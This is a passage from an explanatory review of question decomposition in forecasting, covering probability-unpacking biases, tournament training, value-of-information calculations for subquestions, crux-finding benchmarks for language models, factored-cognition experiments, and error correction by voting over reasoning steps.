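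| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of these has to happen, so the total should be 100%. Each group also gave its outcome a higher probability than the medical literature supported.

The inflation appears when the alternative is a vague "anything else" that covers several possibilities. It disappeared when Redelmeier and colleagues asked medical students about the same patient but gave only two outcomes. One group put the chance of surviving the hospital stay at 78% and another put the chance of dying at 21%, which add up to 99%. This suggests that people don't simply overrate whatever a researcher asks about. The inflation also occurs when people know the possibility was chosen arbitrarily.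 Tversky and Koehler had people use the last digit of their phone number to pick a family size and then estimate the percentage of couples with that many children, and the estimates still added up to more than 100%.

The bias matters for forecasts that add up separate routes to an outcome. If a forecaster lists five ways a government could fall and estimates the probability of each in isolation, all five estimates may be too high, and adding them also adds up the errors. The forecaster can catch some of this by checking that the probabilities of all the outcomes, including "the government survives", add up to 100%. But when a list names only improbable examples, people sometimes give the whole category a lower probability than they would have without the list.

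When a list leaves possibilities out, people make the opposite error and give them too little probability. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied diagrams that engineers use to list what can go wrong with a system. Their diagram showed reasons a car won't start, with branches that included a weak battery, a faulty fuel system and "all other problems". People who saw a version with some branches removed should have assigned the missing share to "all other problems", but they were quite insensitive to what was missing. Experienced garage mechanics made the same mistake as students. Splitting one branch into two also made it seem more important.

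In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested several explanations for why people give too little probability to causes that a fault tree leaves out. One is availability, meaning that people may not think of those causes. Others are that people are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or that they believe the story that comes with the tree. Whatever the reason, a forecaster who lists the main causes of an event and adds a line for "other" should suspect that the estimate for "other" is too low.

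Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities that are about equally specific, and unpacking the alternatives to the one being considered. For a yes-or-no question, this means listing the ways it could end in No as carefully as the ways it could end in Yes. Metaculus's plain bots do a little of this when their prompt asks for one scenario of each kind. Unpacking can also affect practical decisions. In another of the experiments, 20% of medical students ordered a brain scan for a patient with fever and headache when the case notes mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, compared with 32% when the notes also listed more serious conditions.

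### What the Good Judgment Project taught

Unlike the people in these experiments, who answered a few questions in a single session, tournament forecasters work for months and find out how accurate their forecasts were. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored four geopolitical forecasting tournaments for university teams from 2011 to 2015. One team, the Good Judgment Project, collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events, and tested whether training made the volunteers more accurate.

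Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with an untrained control group, and did so consistently over the four years. A forecaster with a Brier score of 0.200 would improve to between 0.188 and 0.178, which is a large gain for so little training.

Some of the training covered decomposition. In *scenario training*, volunteers learned to think of more possible futures, use decision trees and avoid predicting too much change. They also learned to avoid the heart physicians' mistake of giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. *Better forecasting*, a chapter on the project, adds that they practiced exploring assumptions, identifying the drivers of an event and considering the best and worst cases. Other volunteers received *probability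 training*, which taught them to look for similar past cases and to average estimates from models, polls and expert panels.

A decision tree is a form of decomposition, but the gain was measured for the course as a whole. Someone who learns to check how often governments of a certain type have fallen can forecast better without splitting up any questions. Decomposition could even have made forecasts slightly worse, with the rest of the course more than making up for it. To measure the effect of decomposition separately, the project would have needed a group that learned everything except decomposition, or a group that learned only decomposition.

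The record of the project's best forecasters is no stronger evidence that breaking up questions improves accuracy. In a class that Edge (2015) published, Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, named four main reasons for its success: recruiting the right people, letting them interact, training them, and using an algorithm that made the combined forecasts more extreme. Good forecasters may often break up questions, but they differ from other people in many other ways.

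### Decomposition as explanation

Some organizations break up questions mainly to make forecasts more useful to readers. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which runs a public forecasting site, describes its method in *Issue Decomposition* (2022). Its staff start with a broad strategic issue and identify *drivers*, which directly influence where the issue is heading. They may split these into sub-drivers. They then choose *signals*, specific events or measurements that show how a driver is developing, and forecasters give probabilities for them.

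In an invented example, the issue is the risk of war over Taiwan, a driver is Chinese military pressure, and a signal is whether more than a certain number of Chinese aircraft approach the island next quarter. The driver is a cause of the outcome, but the signal may be only an indicator. A forecaster could therefore predict the flights very well and still be bad at predicting a war.

The initiative does have a step called *recomposition*, in which analysts and subject experts use the forecasts to describe where the whole issue is heading. The result can be a dashboard, a report or an index, and need not be a probability. Often it couldn't be scored, because a strategic issue is broader than any question with a clear yes-or-no answer. The method grew out of a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to use clusters of short-term questions as early signs of which long-term scenario is coming.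 This is a sensible way to show policymakers what to watch, but it isn't evidence that they would get a more accurate probability than by asking forecasters the main question directly.

### A review of the evidence and a small test

The review by niplav found several well-known people who multiply conditional probabilities to forecast yes-or-no events, several who argue that this method produces probabilities that are too low, and almost no experiments. It relies heavily on the 2006 survey by Lawrence and colleagues and doesn't mention the 1988 study by Wright, Saunders and Ayton, which tested something very similar. That study had only 36 students, though, so it adds little evidence.

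A reader of the forum version objected that the evidence against decomposition looked just as weak as the evidence for it, so niplav changed the title to *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*. Another reader thought the answer had to be "it depends", and that research could at best show which kinds of decomposition help.

niplav proposed a cheap experiment in which four forecasters would spend 20 minutes on each question, sometimes decomposing it and sometimes not. They could make 70 forecasts in under six hours, though so few would reveal only a very large difference.

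niplav then tried the idea on OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of recruiting people, using 100 Metaculus questions that resolved after the end of April 2023. One prompt asked only for a probability. The other asked the model to list conditions that were together necessary and sufficient for a Yes, estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiply the results. niplav had been 75% confident that the direct forecasts would be better.

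The multiplied forecasts were much more accurate than the direct ones. niplav measured accuracy with the *log score*, the average logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is zero. The direct forecasts scored −0.439 and the multiplied ones −0.206. With natural logarithms, a forecaster would get these scores by always giving the correct answer a probability of 64% and 81%, respectively.

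That is suspiciously good for a 2023 model without web search, and it may mean that many of the questions were easy. If most of them resolved No, a method that pushes probabilities towards zero would have scored well anyway. But the main problem is that the model had to answer the direct prompt without writing anything first, while it wrote out its reasoning for the other prompt. niplav's best guess is that multiplying does push probabilities too low, but that the benefit of thinking harder about the question outweighed this. If so, telling the model to think step by step might work even better, which niplav considered 55% likely.

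## Choosing subquestions that matter

In niplav's test, GPT-4 wrote its own subquestions. A language model can easily write dozens of subquestions that sound relevant to whether the FDA will approve a drug, but the answers to many of them would hardly change the forecast. A subquestion is called a *crux* if its answer would noticeably change the forecast, and a forecaster can roughly calculate how strong a crux it is.

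### What an answer is worth

A forecaster who correctly gives an event X the probability P(X) has an expected Brier score of P(X) × (1 − P(X)). For the drug question that is 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.2304. If the forecaster learns that the answer to some subquestion is *c*, the forecast moves to P(X | *c*). On average over the possible answers, the expected score falls (improves) by

Σ P(*c*) × (P(X | *c*) − P(X))²,

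where Σ means adding up the terms for all the answers. For the trial result, this gives

0.4 × (0.6 − 0.36)² + 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.36)² = 0.0230 + 0.0154 = 0.0384,

or a sixth of the initial 0.2304. The table below does the same for other subquestions about the drug. The figures for sales staff and the safety scare are new inventions.

| Subquestion | Chance of Yes | Forecast if Yes | Forecast if No | Value |
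|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the FDA decide before the deadline? | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.0504 |
| Will the company hire sales staff? | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.0400 |
| Will the last trial succeed? | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.0384 |
| Will the FDA accept the application for review? | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.0144 |
| Will a safety scare end the application? | 0.02 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.0026 |

A subquestion can be essential to the outcome and still be a poor choice. The FDA has to accept the application for review, but it probably will, and learning that it did only moves the forecast from 0.36 to 0.40. A safety scare would be a disaster for the company, but it is so unlikely that asking about it is worth about a fifteenth as much as asking about the trial.

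These values can't simply be added up. If the company hires sales staff only because the trial succeeded, a forecaster who already knows the trial result learns nothing from the hiring.

### When the answer has to be estimated

The gain of 0.0384 comes from knowing the trial result, and a forecaster who has to predict the result gains less. Suppose that research will move the estimated chance of success from 0.4 to either 0.7 or 0.2. The forecast for the drug then moves to 0.48 or 0.28, and the expected gain is 0.0096. The research moves the estimate half as far as the actual result would, which gives a quarter of the benefit because the formula squares the change. If the research doesn't move the estimate at all, the subquestion adds no expected gain.

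A subquestion helps in practice only if the forecaster can estimate its answer well. But the subquestions with the highest values, such as "Will the FDA be satisfied with the evidence for this drug?", are often as hard to answer as the original question.

The calculation also relies on the forecaster's own conditional probabilities. The overconfident forecaster from the first section, who gives a probability of 0.8 after a successful trial and 0.1 after a failed one, would value the trial result at 0.118, but the real gain would be about 0.017.

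Looking up more cases of the same kind soon adds little. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the value of one more result, when all the cases are alike, as *m*(1 − *m*)/(*n* + 3)², where *n* is the number of cases already seen and *m* is the current estimate. Someone who started with no idea of the approval rate, then learned that the FDA had approved 8 of 23 similar drugs, would estimate 0.36. A 24th case would improve the expected score by only 0.0003, less than a hundredth of the value of the trial result. Asking how this drug differs from the other 23 would be more useful.

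Researchers often measure the value of an answer in *bits* instead. They replace P(X) × (1 − P(X)) with the *entropy*, −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is 1 bit for a coin flip and 0 for a certainty. The rest of the calculation is the same. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, show in general which measures of information correspond to which measures of uncertainty. The drug question starts with 0.943 bits of uncertainty, and the trial result removes 0.121 bits on average. Measuring in bits gives more weight than the Brier score does to answers that push a probability close to 0 or 1, so the two measures can rank subquestions differently.

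### Asking experts what would change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute interviewed people to look for cruxes. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that uses a simple diagram of events, each marked with how much it would raise or lower the probability of a final outcome. The outcome in this study was human extinction caused by AI before 2100.

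Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees first estimated the probability of extinction. They then brainstormed events that could happen by an early date such as 2030, had at least a 10% chance, and would raise that probability a lot. They picked the best event, made it more concrete, and estimated the probability of extinction if it happened. Then they did the same for two later dates. There was a $1,000 prize for interviewees whose ideas led to the most valuable questions.

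McCaslin and colleagues turned the ideas into 75 questions with precise criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute judging each question, and colleagues who knew the experts' views well ranked the questions on the experts' behalf. The selected questions went into a slower survey, which took about 20 minutes per question. The researchers scored each question by the percentage of a person's uncertainty, measured in bits, that the answer would remove on average.

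For comparison, they scored popular AI questions from Metaculus and another platform, Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The popular questions were a fairly weak comparison, since people had picked them because they were interesting, not because they were informative about extinction.

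Single respondents also strongly influenced the averages. The top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would shut many people out of things like bank accounts, elections or housing. Its average score was 3.55%, compared with 0.28% for the best of the popular questions. But one superforecaster gave this event a 0.5% chance and said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, which means the question would remove 25% of that person's uncertainty. Without that response, the average would have been about 0.5%. The measure matters too, because under the Brier formula the same response implies a reduction of only about 5%.

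The screening was also unreliable. As a check, the researchers included a question picked at random from the bottom half of the rankings. When actual experts scored the 2030 questions, it came second.

Seven of the superforecasters also estimated the risk of extinction under all 16 combinations of answers to four top questions. They thought extinction would be 10.7 times as likely if all four events happened. Multiplying the average increases they had given for each event separately yields a factor of about 1,400, which would raise their average risk estimate from 0.25% to far above 100%. Outliers inflate those averages, but the gap is still a good reason not to treat cruxes as independent.

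All these scores measure how much people expect to change their minds. Nobody can yet check whether those changes would make their forecasts more accurate, because the survey questions only start to resolve in 2030.

### Subquestions written by language models

Interviewing experts takes a lot of work, so it would help if language models could choose good subquestions themselves. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, a model read up to ten news articles and wrote one subquestion that should resolve within a given 30-day period. Another model then determined whether and when the subquestion had resolved. The researchers compared the original question's average market price in the 24 hours before the subquestion resolved with its average in the 24 hours after, and converted the change to bits.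 Subquestions without a clear answer scored zero.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, averaging 0.016 bits. Picking a moment at random would have scored 0.007 bits, nearly half as much, because market prices are always moving a little. Picking the moment of the biggest move with hindsight would have scored 0.129 bits, but no model could reach that because some news comes as a surprise. Only Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 beat random timing by a statistically significant margin, and the tests didn't correct for the number of models.

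More capable models wrote better subquestions. Their scores had a 0.90 correlation with a general index of capability, which suggests that newer models would do better. The researchers couldn't test the latest models because the questions covered events since September 2025, which those models might already know about.

Even these modest subquestions helped forecasters who knew the answers. When Dai and colleagues gave three smaller models one of Opus 4.6's subquestions and its answer, their average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. A real forecaster would have to estimate the answer, so the gain would be smaller.

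Small differences in the wording of subquestions had large effects on their scores. One market was about whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Opus 4.6's subquestion was whether the French police would identify or arrest a suspect, while DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether a suspect would be arrested *and* charged. The police arrested two suspects on 25 October and the market moved, so the first subquestion scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders already expected them, and the second subquestion scored 0.002 bits.

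Unrelated news can also move the price on the same day, so the score of any single subquestion is unreliable. The averages are more reliable because the random-timing baseline includes the market's usual movements.

### Where a model's own forecasts disagree

If a model forecasts the same question several times and gets different answers, the reasons for the disagreement are another source of subquestions. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the model can name these reasons beforehand, which would take much less computation. The paper defines a crux as a subquestion on which a model's separate runs disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. This is narrower than the usual meaning. If every run assumes that a drug's trial will succeed, the trial is not a crux by this definition, even if the forecast depends heavily on it.

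They used two sets of forecasts:

- **Metaculus.** The small model GPT-5 nano forecast 15 events about 30 times each, doing its own web searches every time. A larger model, GPT-5.4, named cruxes in advance after seeing only the text of the question.
- **Basketball.** GPT-5.4 nano forecast 59 games of the US college tournament nine times each. There were three scouting reports on each team, and each run read one report per team. The same model named cruxes in advance after reading all of them.

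A model identified the actual cruxes by comparing pairs of finished forecasts and listing the factual points on which they differed. The researchers took 25 of these and 25 of the cruxes named in advance, and grouped the ones that amounted to the same question. The *overlap* is the share of groups that contain cruxes from both lists. As a baseline, they kept the groups but shuffled the labels that marked which list each crux came from. They also tried extracting the cruxes from a single finished forecast, which takes less compute than comparing many runs.

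| Source of the cruxes | Basketball: overlap (shuffled baseline) | Metaculus: overlap (shuffled baseline) |
|---|---|---|
| Named in advance | 13.4% (39.2%) | 39.9% (70.9%) |
| Extracted from one forecast | 18.8% (25.1%) | 48.5% (44.0%) |

Cruxes named in advance had less overlap than the baseline in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 events. Cruxes extracted from one forecast came much closer to the baseline, and matched it on Metaculus.

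The random-shuffle baseline is roughly the overlap two lists would have if they came from the same source. A score below it means that the lists differ systematically, not that the model did worse than it would by guessing subquestions at random. For example, one crux that the model named in advance for the game between Iowa State and Kentucky was whether free throws would be decisive, while one from the finished forecasts was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Asking the model for equally specific cruxes narrowed the gap to the baseline in basketball by about a third, but the overlap stayed at about 17%.

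The turnovers example also shows the main limitation of the test, which is based on what a model's own forecasts disagree on, and that may not be what decides the event. Two runs can disagree about an old game just because they read different reports. "Will free throws be decisive?" might be the better subquestion and still count as a miss. Reber and colleagues gave every crux equal weight and didn't test whether the missed cruxes would have changed the forecasts much.

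The Metaculus result is also weaker because the model naming the cruxes had no search results. On a question about Frontier Airlines going bankrupt, some of the disagreements involved a rival airline's restructuring and a bankruptcy-risk score, which the runs had found online. A second sample of cruxes named in advance also changed the Metaculus gap by about ten points, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The basketball result is stronger because the model naming the cruxes had read everything the forecasts were based on.

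Someone building an AI forecaster can find the subquestions that matter by running it several times and looking at where the runs disagree. In the basketball games, five of the nine runs together found 61% of the distinct cruxes. If the runs disagree about something that has already happened, the forecaster can often look it up.

### Causes and early indicators

The formula for the value of a subquestion doesn't distinguish causes from indicators. In the table, hiring sales staff is worth slightly more than the trial result, even though it has no influence on the FDA. Conditional trees don't distinguish them either. McCaslin and colleagues let people use any event that would change their minds, whether or not it was a cause.

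Early indicators are useful because they can be known sooner and because one indicator can reflect several causes, including some that outsiders can't observe, such as what the company privately thinks of its data. But a forecaster needs to know *why* an indicator is correlated with the outcome. One conditional-tree question was whether, by 2070, there would still be no AI system that was both highly capable and demonstrably safe. The experts thought extinction would be about 1.5 times as likely if the answer was Yes. The superforecasters thought it would be slightly *less* likely, perhaps because they took a Yes as a sign that nobody had built such capable AI.

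Market reactions can also be misleading. GPT-5.4 came third on CruxBench, but its subquestions hardly helped the smaller models forecast. Dai and colleagues read the subquestions and found that many of the highest-scoring ones were about public announcements or statements of intent, not concrete actions. Such statements may move a market for a while without making the outcome much easier to predict.

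Causal subquestions are most useful when conditions change. If the company gets a new boss who always hires early, hiring no longer predicts approval, but a successful trial still helps persuade the FDA. When conditions are stable, a forecaster has no good reason to prefer a cause to an indicator that is more informative and easier to check. Burns and Pearl also found little sign that people judge probabilities better when they reason from causes.

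### Drafting, testing and discarding

These findings suggest a procedure, although nobody seems to have tested it as a whole:

1. Make a direct forecast several times and list the points on which the runs disagree. Separately, ask for subquestions without reference to those runs, since the two methods find different things. Include some unexciting ones, because McCaslin and colleagues noticed that their interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events.
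2. Write each subquestion so that someone who has never seen the main question could answer it. Bosse and colleagues give this rule to the AI that drafts subquestions for their forecaster, and also tell it to avoid near-certain answers and variations on the original question. Ask about the earliest event that would carry the news, such as the arrest and not the charges.
3. Estimate the probability of each answer and the forecast that would follow from it, then calculate the value. *Value of Information* (2026) describes an AI agent that does something similar before asking its user a question, by simulating the possible answers. Check that the forecasts for the different answers, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the direct forecast.
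4. Work out how far the available research could move the estimate of the answer, and reduce the value accordingly. A subquestion with a value of 0.01 that a quick search can settle is better than one with a value of 0.05 that nobody can answer.
5. Answer the best subquestion first and recalculate the others, since some of them will now be worth much less. Stop when the next one would hardly change the forecast.

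For the drug question, the third step removes the safety scare. The FDA's timing has the highest value, but it stays on the list only if the forecaster can find out how long similar reviews took. If the trial result is already public, the forecaster should look it up first and then check whether the hiring of sales staff still adds information.

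## Answering subquestions separately: the factored cognition experiments

One person or model can answer all of a forecaster's subquestions, or separate workers can each answer one without seeing the rest. The second arrangement is called *factored cognition*. The hypothesis behind it is that workers can solve a large, hard problem by completing many small tasks, even if none of them sees the whole problem.

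Isolating the workers could make a forecast more accurate. Someone who expects the FDA to approve the drug may read an ambiguous trial result too favorably. A worker who only has to say whether the trial met its main goal has no conclusion to defend. Short, separate answers are also easier to inspect than one long argument. But a worker may need context it wasn't given to understand the question, and workers that are copies of the same model may all make the same mistake.

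### Ought's experiments with people

The nonprofit Ought tested factored cognition on people because the language models of the time were too weak for open-ended reasoning. Its *What we do and why* (2019) describes early experiments in which participants split a task into pieces, handed them out and combined the results. Any reasonably interesting task needed a huge number of pieces, so Ought switched to having participants break up the checking of answers.

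In one of these experiments, a judge had to work out what a music critic thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review gave different answers. One was honest and the other was trying to fool the judge, though neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six further questions. The experts again gave two competing answers to each question, and a new judge chose between them in the same way.

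Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. Participants didn't discover good strategies just by playing. One person's misreading could also let the dishonest expert win, so Ought concluded that several people should do each piece and vote. The number of pieces again became unmanageable. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without settling the original question.

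Ought (2020) then tried a simpler experiment. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's movie reviews and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert backed the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotes, and a second expert added opposing quotes. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, such as a subclaim and its quotes, and estimated how likely that step was to be true. A claim passed only if every step passed.

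With the best cutoffs for passing a step, the judges reached the right verdict on 69% of 49 claims. They accepted only one of the 25 false claims but also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose these cutoffs after seeing the results, so the 69% is weaker evidence than it appears. Similar tuning produced 55% for judges who guessed without seeing any evidence, and two other cutoffs gave 59% and 55% for the full arguments. A version without subclaims reached 65%, which is too close to 69% to show that adding subclaims helped.

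One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the supporting quotes called the characters "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". A judge who sees only those quotes will probably picture teenagers. The rest of the review shows that the characters are immature adults (one is a college graduate), but no short quote conveys this. With a middling cutoff, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing.

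Some problems are easier to split into parts that can be solved separately. *Solving math problems by relay* describes an experiment in which people passed problems to one another in short turns. One problem required a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which someone could program in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. "Has the FDA accepted the application?" is a subquestion of this kind. "How worried is the FDA about side effects?" is more like the movie review, because the answer may depend on hints scattered across many documents.

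### Splitting up scientific papers

Ought later gave the small tasks to language models. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, describe a method in which a developer starts with a simple breakdown and runs it on examples with known answers. The developer then looks through the record of each step to find the one that failed, and improves that step or splits it further. They tried this on three tasks:

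| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo used in a medical trial | 25% | 65% |
| Report how well participants stuck to a treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about papers on language processing | 38% | 69% |

These are large gains, although the placebo test used only 20 papers. On the two medical tasks, the starting method picked the paragraph that looked most relevant and had a model answer from it. Its most common mistake on the second task was to answer that the paper didn't mention how well participants stuck to the treatment. In all 51 of these cases, the paragraph it had picked didn't mention this.

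Reppert and colleagues also had the model decide whether a trial had used a placebo, and refining the breakdown raised accuracy from 71% to 98%. Part of the new breakdown copied the researchers' reasoning by listing the groups in the trial, describing each one, and checking whether any of them received a placebo, but this added almost nothing. Nearly all the improvement came from asking the same question about every paragraph and combining the answers, and a crude keyword search did almost as well (94%). So the breakdown helped mainly because it found evidence that the simple method had missed.

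Even correct answers to all the subquestions don't guarantee a correct final answer. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which language models got about 40% of questions wrong after answering every subquestion correctly.

### More faithful but less accurate

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) specifically tested the effect of answering subquestions in isolation. They gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections. These covered school science, common misconceptions and problems that take several steps, such as whether Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch.

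The researchers compared three methods:

- **Chain of thought.** The model reasons step by step in ordinary prose and then answers.
- **Decomposition in one context.** The model writes subquestions (what kind of animal is Scooby-Doo, how big is a Great Dane, how big is a kangaroo's pouch?) and answers them in one continuous text.
- **Decomposition in separate contexts.** The model writes the subquestions, and fresh copies of it each answer one without seeing the original question. The model then reads all the answers and gives a final one.

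The experiments mainly tested *faithfulness*, which is how well the written reasoning reflects what led the model to its answer. The researchers inserted mistakes into the reasoning and cut it short. A model that gives the same answer anyway probably wasn't relying on what it wrote. They also had the user suggest a wrong answer, to see whether the model would be swayed without mentioning the suggestion in its reasoning.

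| | Chain of thought | One context | Separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher is more faithful) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | 64.7% | 56.5% | 72.6% |

Answering subquestions in separate contexts made the reasoning more faithful by all of these measures, but lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. Accuracy barely fell when the model wrote subquestions and answered them in one context, so the loss seems to come from answering them separately. Some subquestions made no sense on their own, and the model sometimes asked them again without fixing them. Accuracy with separate contexts was still higher than the 79.7% the model scored when it answered directly after seeing some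 worked examples.

When the user suggests a wrong answer, separate contexts instead give the most accurate answers, by about eight points, because the prompts for the subquestions don't include the suggestion. Accuracy still falls by nine points, since the prompt for the final step does include it. This is good evidence that isolation can protect against anchoring, at least in a 2023 model. In another test, making "A" the correct answer to every worked example barely affected any of the three methods.

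Faithfulness can also reduce accuracy, because a model that actually relies on its subanswers will carry their mistakes into its final answer. The second row of the table measures this effect.

### Models that already break problems up

Newer *reasoning models* write out a long train of thought before answering and often break a problem into parts without being told to. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether ready-made subquestions still help in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*. Their 1,433 factual questions, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital, came from six collections, and they checked every breakdown by hand. The models had no web access. The table shows simple averages over the six collections, with changes in percentage points.

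| Model | Direct accuracy | Change with all subquestions in one prompt | Change with subquestions answered separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.1% | +11.0 | +12.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2% | +11.5 | +11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | +0.6 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6% | +0.3 | −3.7 |

The two weaker models improved a lot, though some of that may come from writing more before answering, which was also the problem with niplav's test of GPT-4. The two stronger models gained almost nothing from seeing the subquestions and got worse when they had to answer them separately. Those two were among the best models of late 2025, and there is little reason to expect their successors to benefit more from subquestions.

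Decomposition still helped flag likely errors by the stronger models. When GPT-5.1's direct answer differed from its decomposed one, the direct answer was more likely to be wrong. In four of the six collections, when all the subquestions were in one prompt, this check separated right from wrong answers better than asking the model whether it was sure. The check doesn't identify the right answer, though. In two-thirds of the disagreements that Madhwal and colleagues examined in the strongest models, both answers were wrong.

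If a model does need help, one subquestion may be enough. In *One More Question is Enough*, Wang, Sabanis and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to write supporting questions for problems about financial documents. They added these questions to another model's prompt and rewarded the small model most when its questions turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reward did not favor brevity, yet the trained model wrote an average of 1.2 questions per problem, compared with 7.3 for GPT-4o.

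The extra questions raised GPT-3.5's average accuracy from 47.1% to 57.6% and GPT-4o's from 62.5% to 65.4%. They barely changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average (67.9% to 68.5%). OpenAI's o3-mini, the only reasoning model in the main comparison, got worse on all four sets of problems, and its average fell from 67.9% to 59.1%.

But finding the right question mattered more than keeping the list short. Wang and colleagues also showed ordinary models five handwritten examples of short, pointed breakdowns. Across three models and two sets of problems, accuracy averaged 52.0%, about the same as with a more detailed breakdown (52.1%) and well below the trained model's 57.1%.

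### Step errors, checking and voting

A long chain of reasoning can go wrong at any step. If each step is right with probability *p*, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, then all *t* steps are right with probability *p*^*t*. Twenty steps at 98% reliability give

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67,

so about a third of such chains contain a mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find how long a chain can get before its chance of success falls to *s*, which is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. At 98% reliability, a chain has an even chance of getting through 34 steps, and at 99% it has an even chance of getting through 69.

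Actual models can do worse than the formula because they become less reliable as a task goes on. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. The open model Qwen3-32B almost never got the first step wrong, but within 15 steps more than half its runs contained an error. This happens partly because models without a reasoning mode make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Later accuracy fell when the researchers planted wrong totals in the history, and hiding the history helped. Isolation is useful here because it hides old mistakes from the model. The reasoning models the researchers tested didn't make more mistakes after seeing earlier ones.

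Another remedy is to correct errors at every step. Suppose several copies of a model answer each step independently, and the process stops when one answer is *k* votes ahead. If there is only one plausible wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*).

Here is what that and some simpler rules do to the chain of twenty steps:

| Rule | One step | Twenty steps |
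|---|---|---|
| A single answer | 98% | 67% |
| A check that finds and fixes 90% of mistakes | 99.8% | 96% |
| Majority of three answers | 99.88% | 97.7% |
| First answer to lead by two votes | 99.96% | 99.2% |
| First answer to lead by three votes | 99.999% | 99.98% |

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the last rule on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, covered one move. The prompt gave the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. The system threw away answers that were badly formatted or too long, since those often came from faulty reasoning. The system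 solved the puzzle without an error.

Meyerson and colleagues tested whether unreliable steps could produce a reliable solution to the Towers of Hanoi, which a short conventional program can also solve. They made the task easier by supplying the strategy. They also note that voting works only if the right answer to each step is more likely than any single wrong answer.

Voting also depends on the copies making different mistakes. If half of the 2% error rate comes from steps that every copy gets wrong, voting can raise reliability to at most 99% per step, or 82% over twenty steps, however many copies vote. In the puzzle, GPT-4.1 mini's errors were mostly independent, and two runs over the same 10,000 sample moves never failed on the same one. But in the full run, the first two answers to a move were both wrong more often than would happen by chance, and one move took 18 rounds of voting.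 Discarding suspicious answers reduced these shared errors. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling of LLMs*, point out that the most common answer can still be wrong if many copies make the same mistake.

### When there is no answer to check

The 67% for the chain of twenty steps and the 36% for the drug question both come from multiplying probabilities, but the 67% is the chance that the chain contains no mistakes, so better checking can raise it. The 36% is the chance that the FDA approves the drug in time. It would be 36% even for a forecaster who never made a mistake, and better checking doesn't make approval more likely.

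Anyone can immediately check whether a move in the Towers of Hanoi is right. If five copies of a model all give the drug a 50% chance of approval once its application has passed the earlier steps, nobody can check that estimate today. Even the FDA's decision won't show whether it was right, because a single approval or rejection is compatible with almost any probability. A vote among the copies shows only that they agree. Averaging their answers removes some random error, but not the biases they share.

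*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) develops a theory of how agents can correct one another and treats the million-step puzzle as an example of the design it recommends. The theory leaves out debates between models because their messages are "soft, persuasive, and sometimes confidently wrong". Forecasting arguments, such as one about what the FDA will do, have the same problem.

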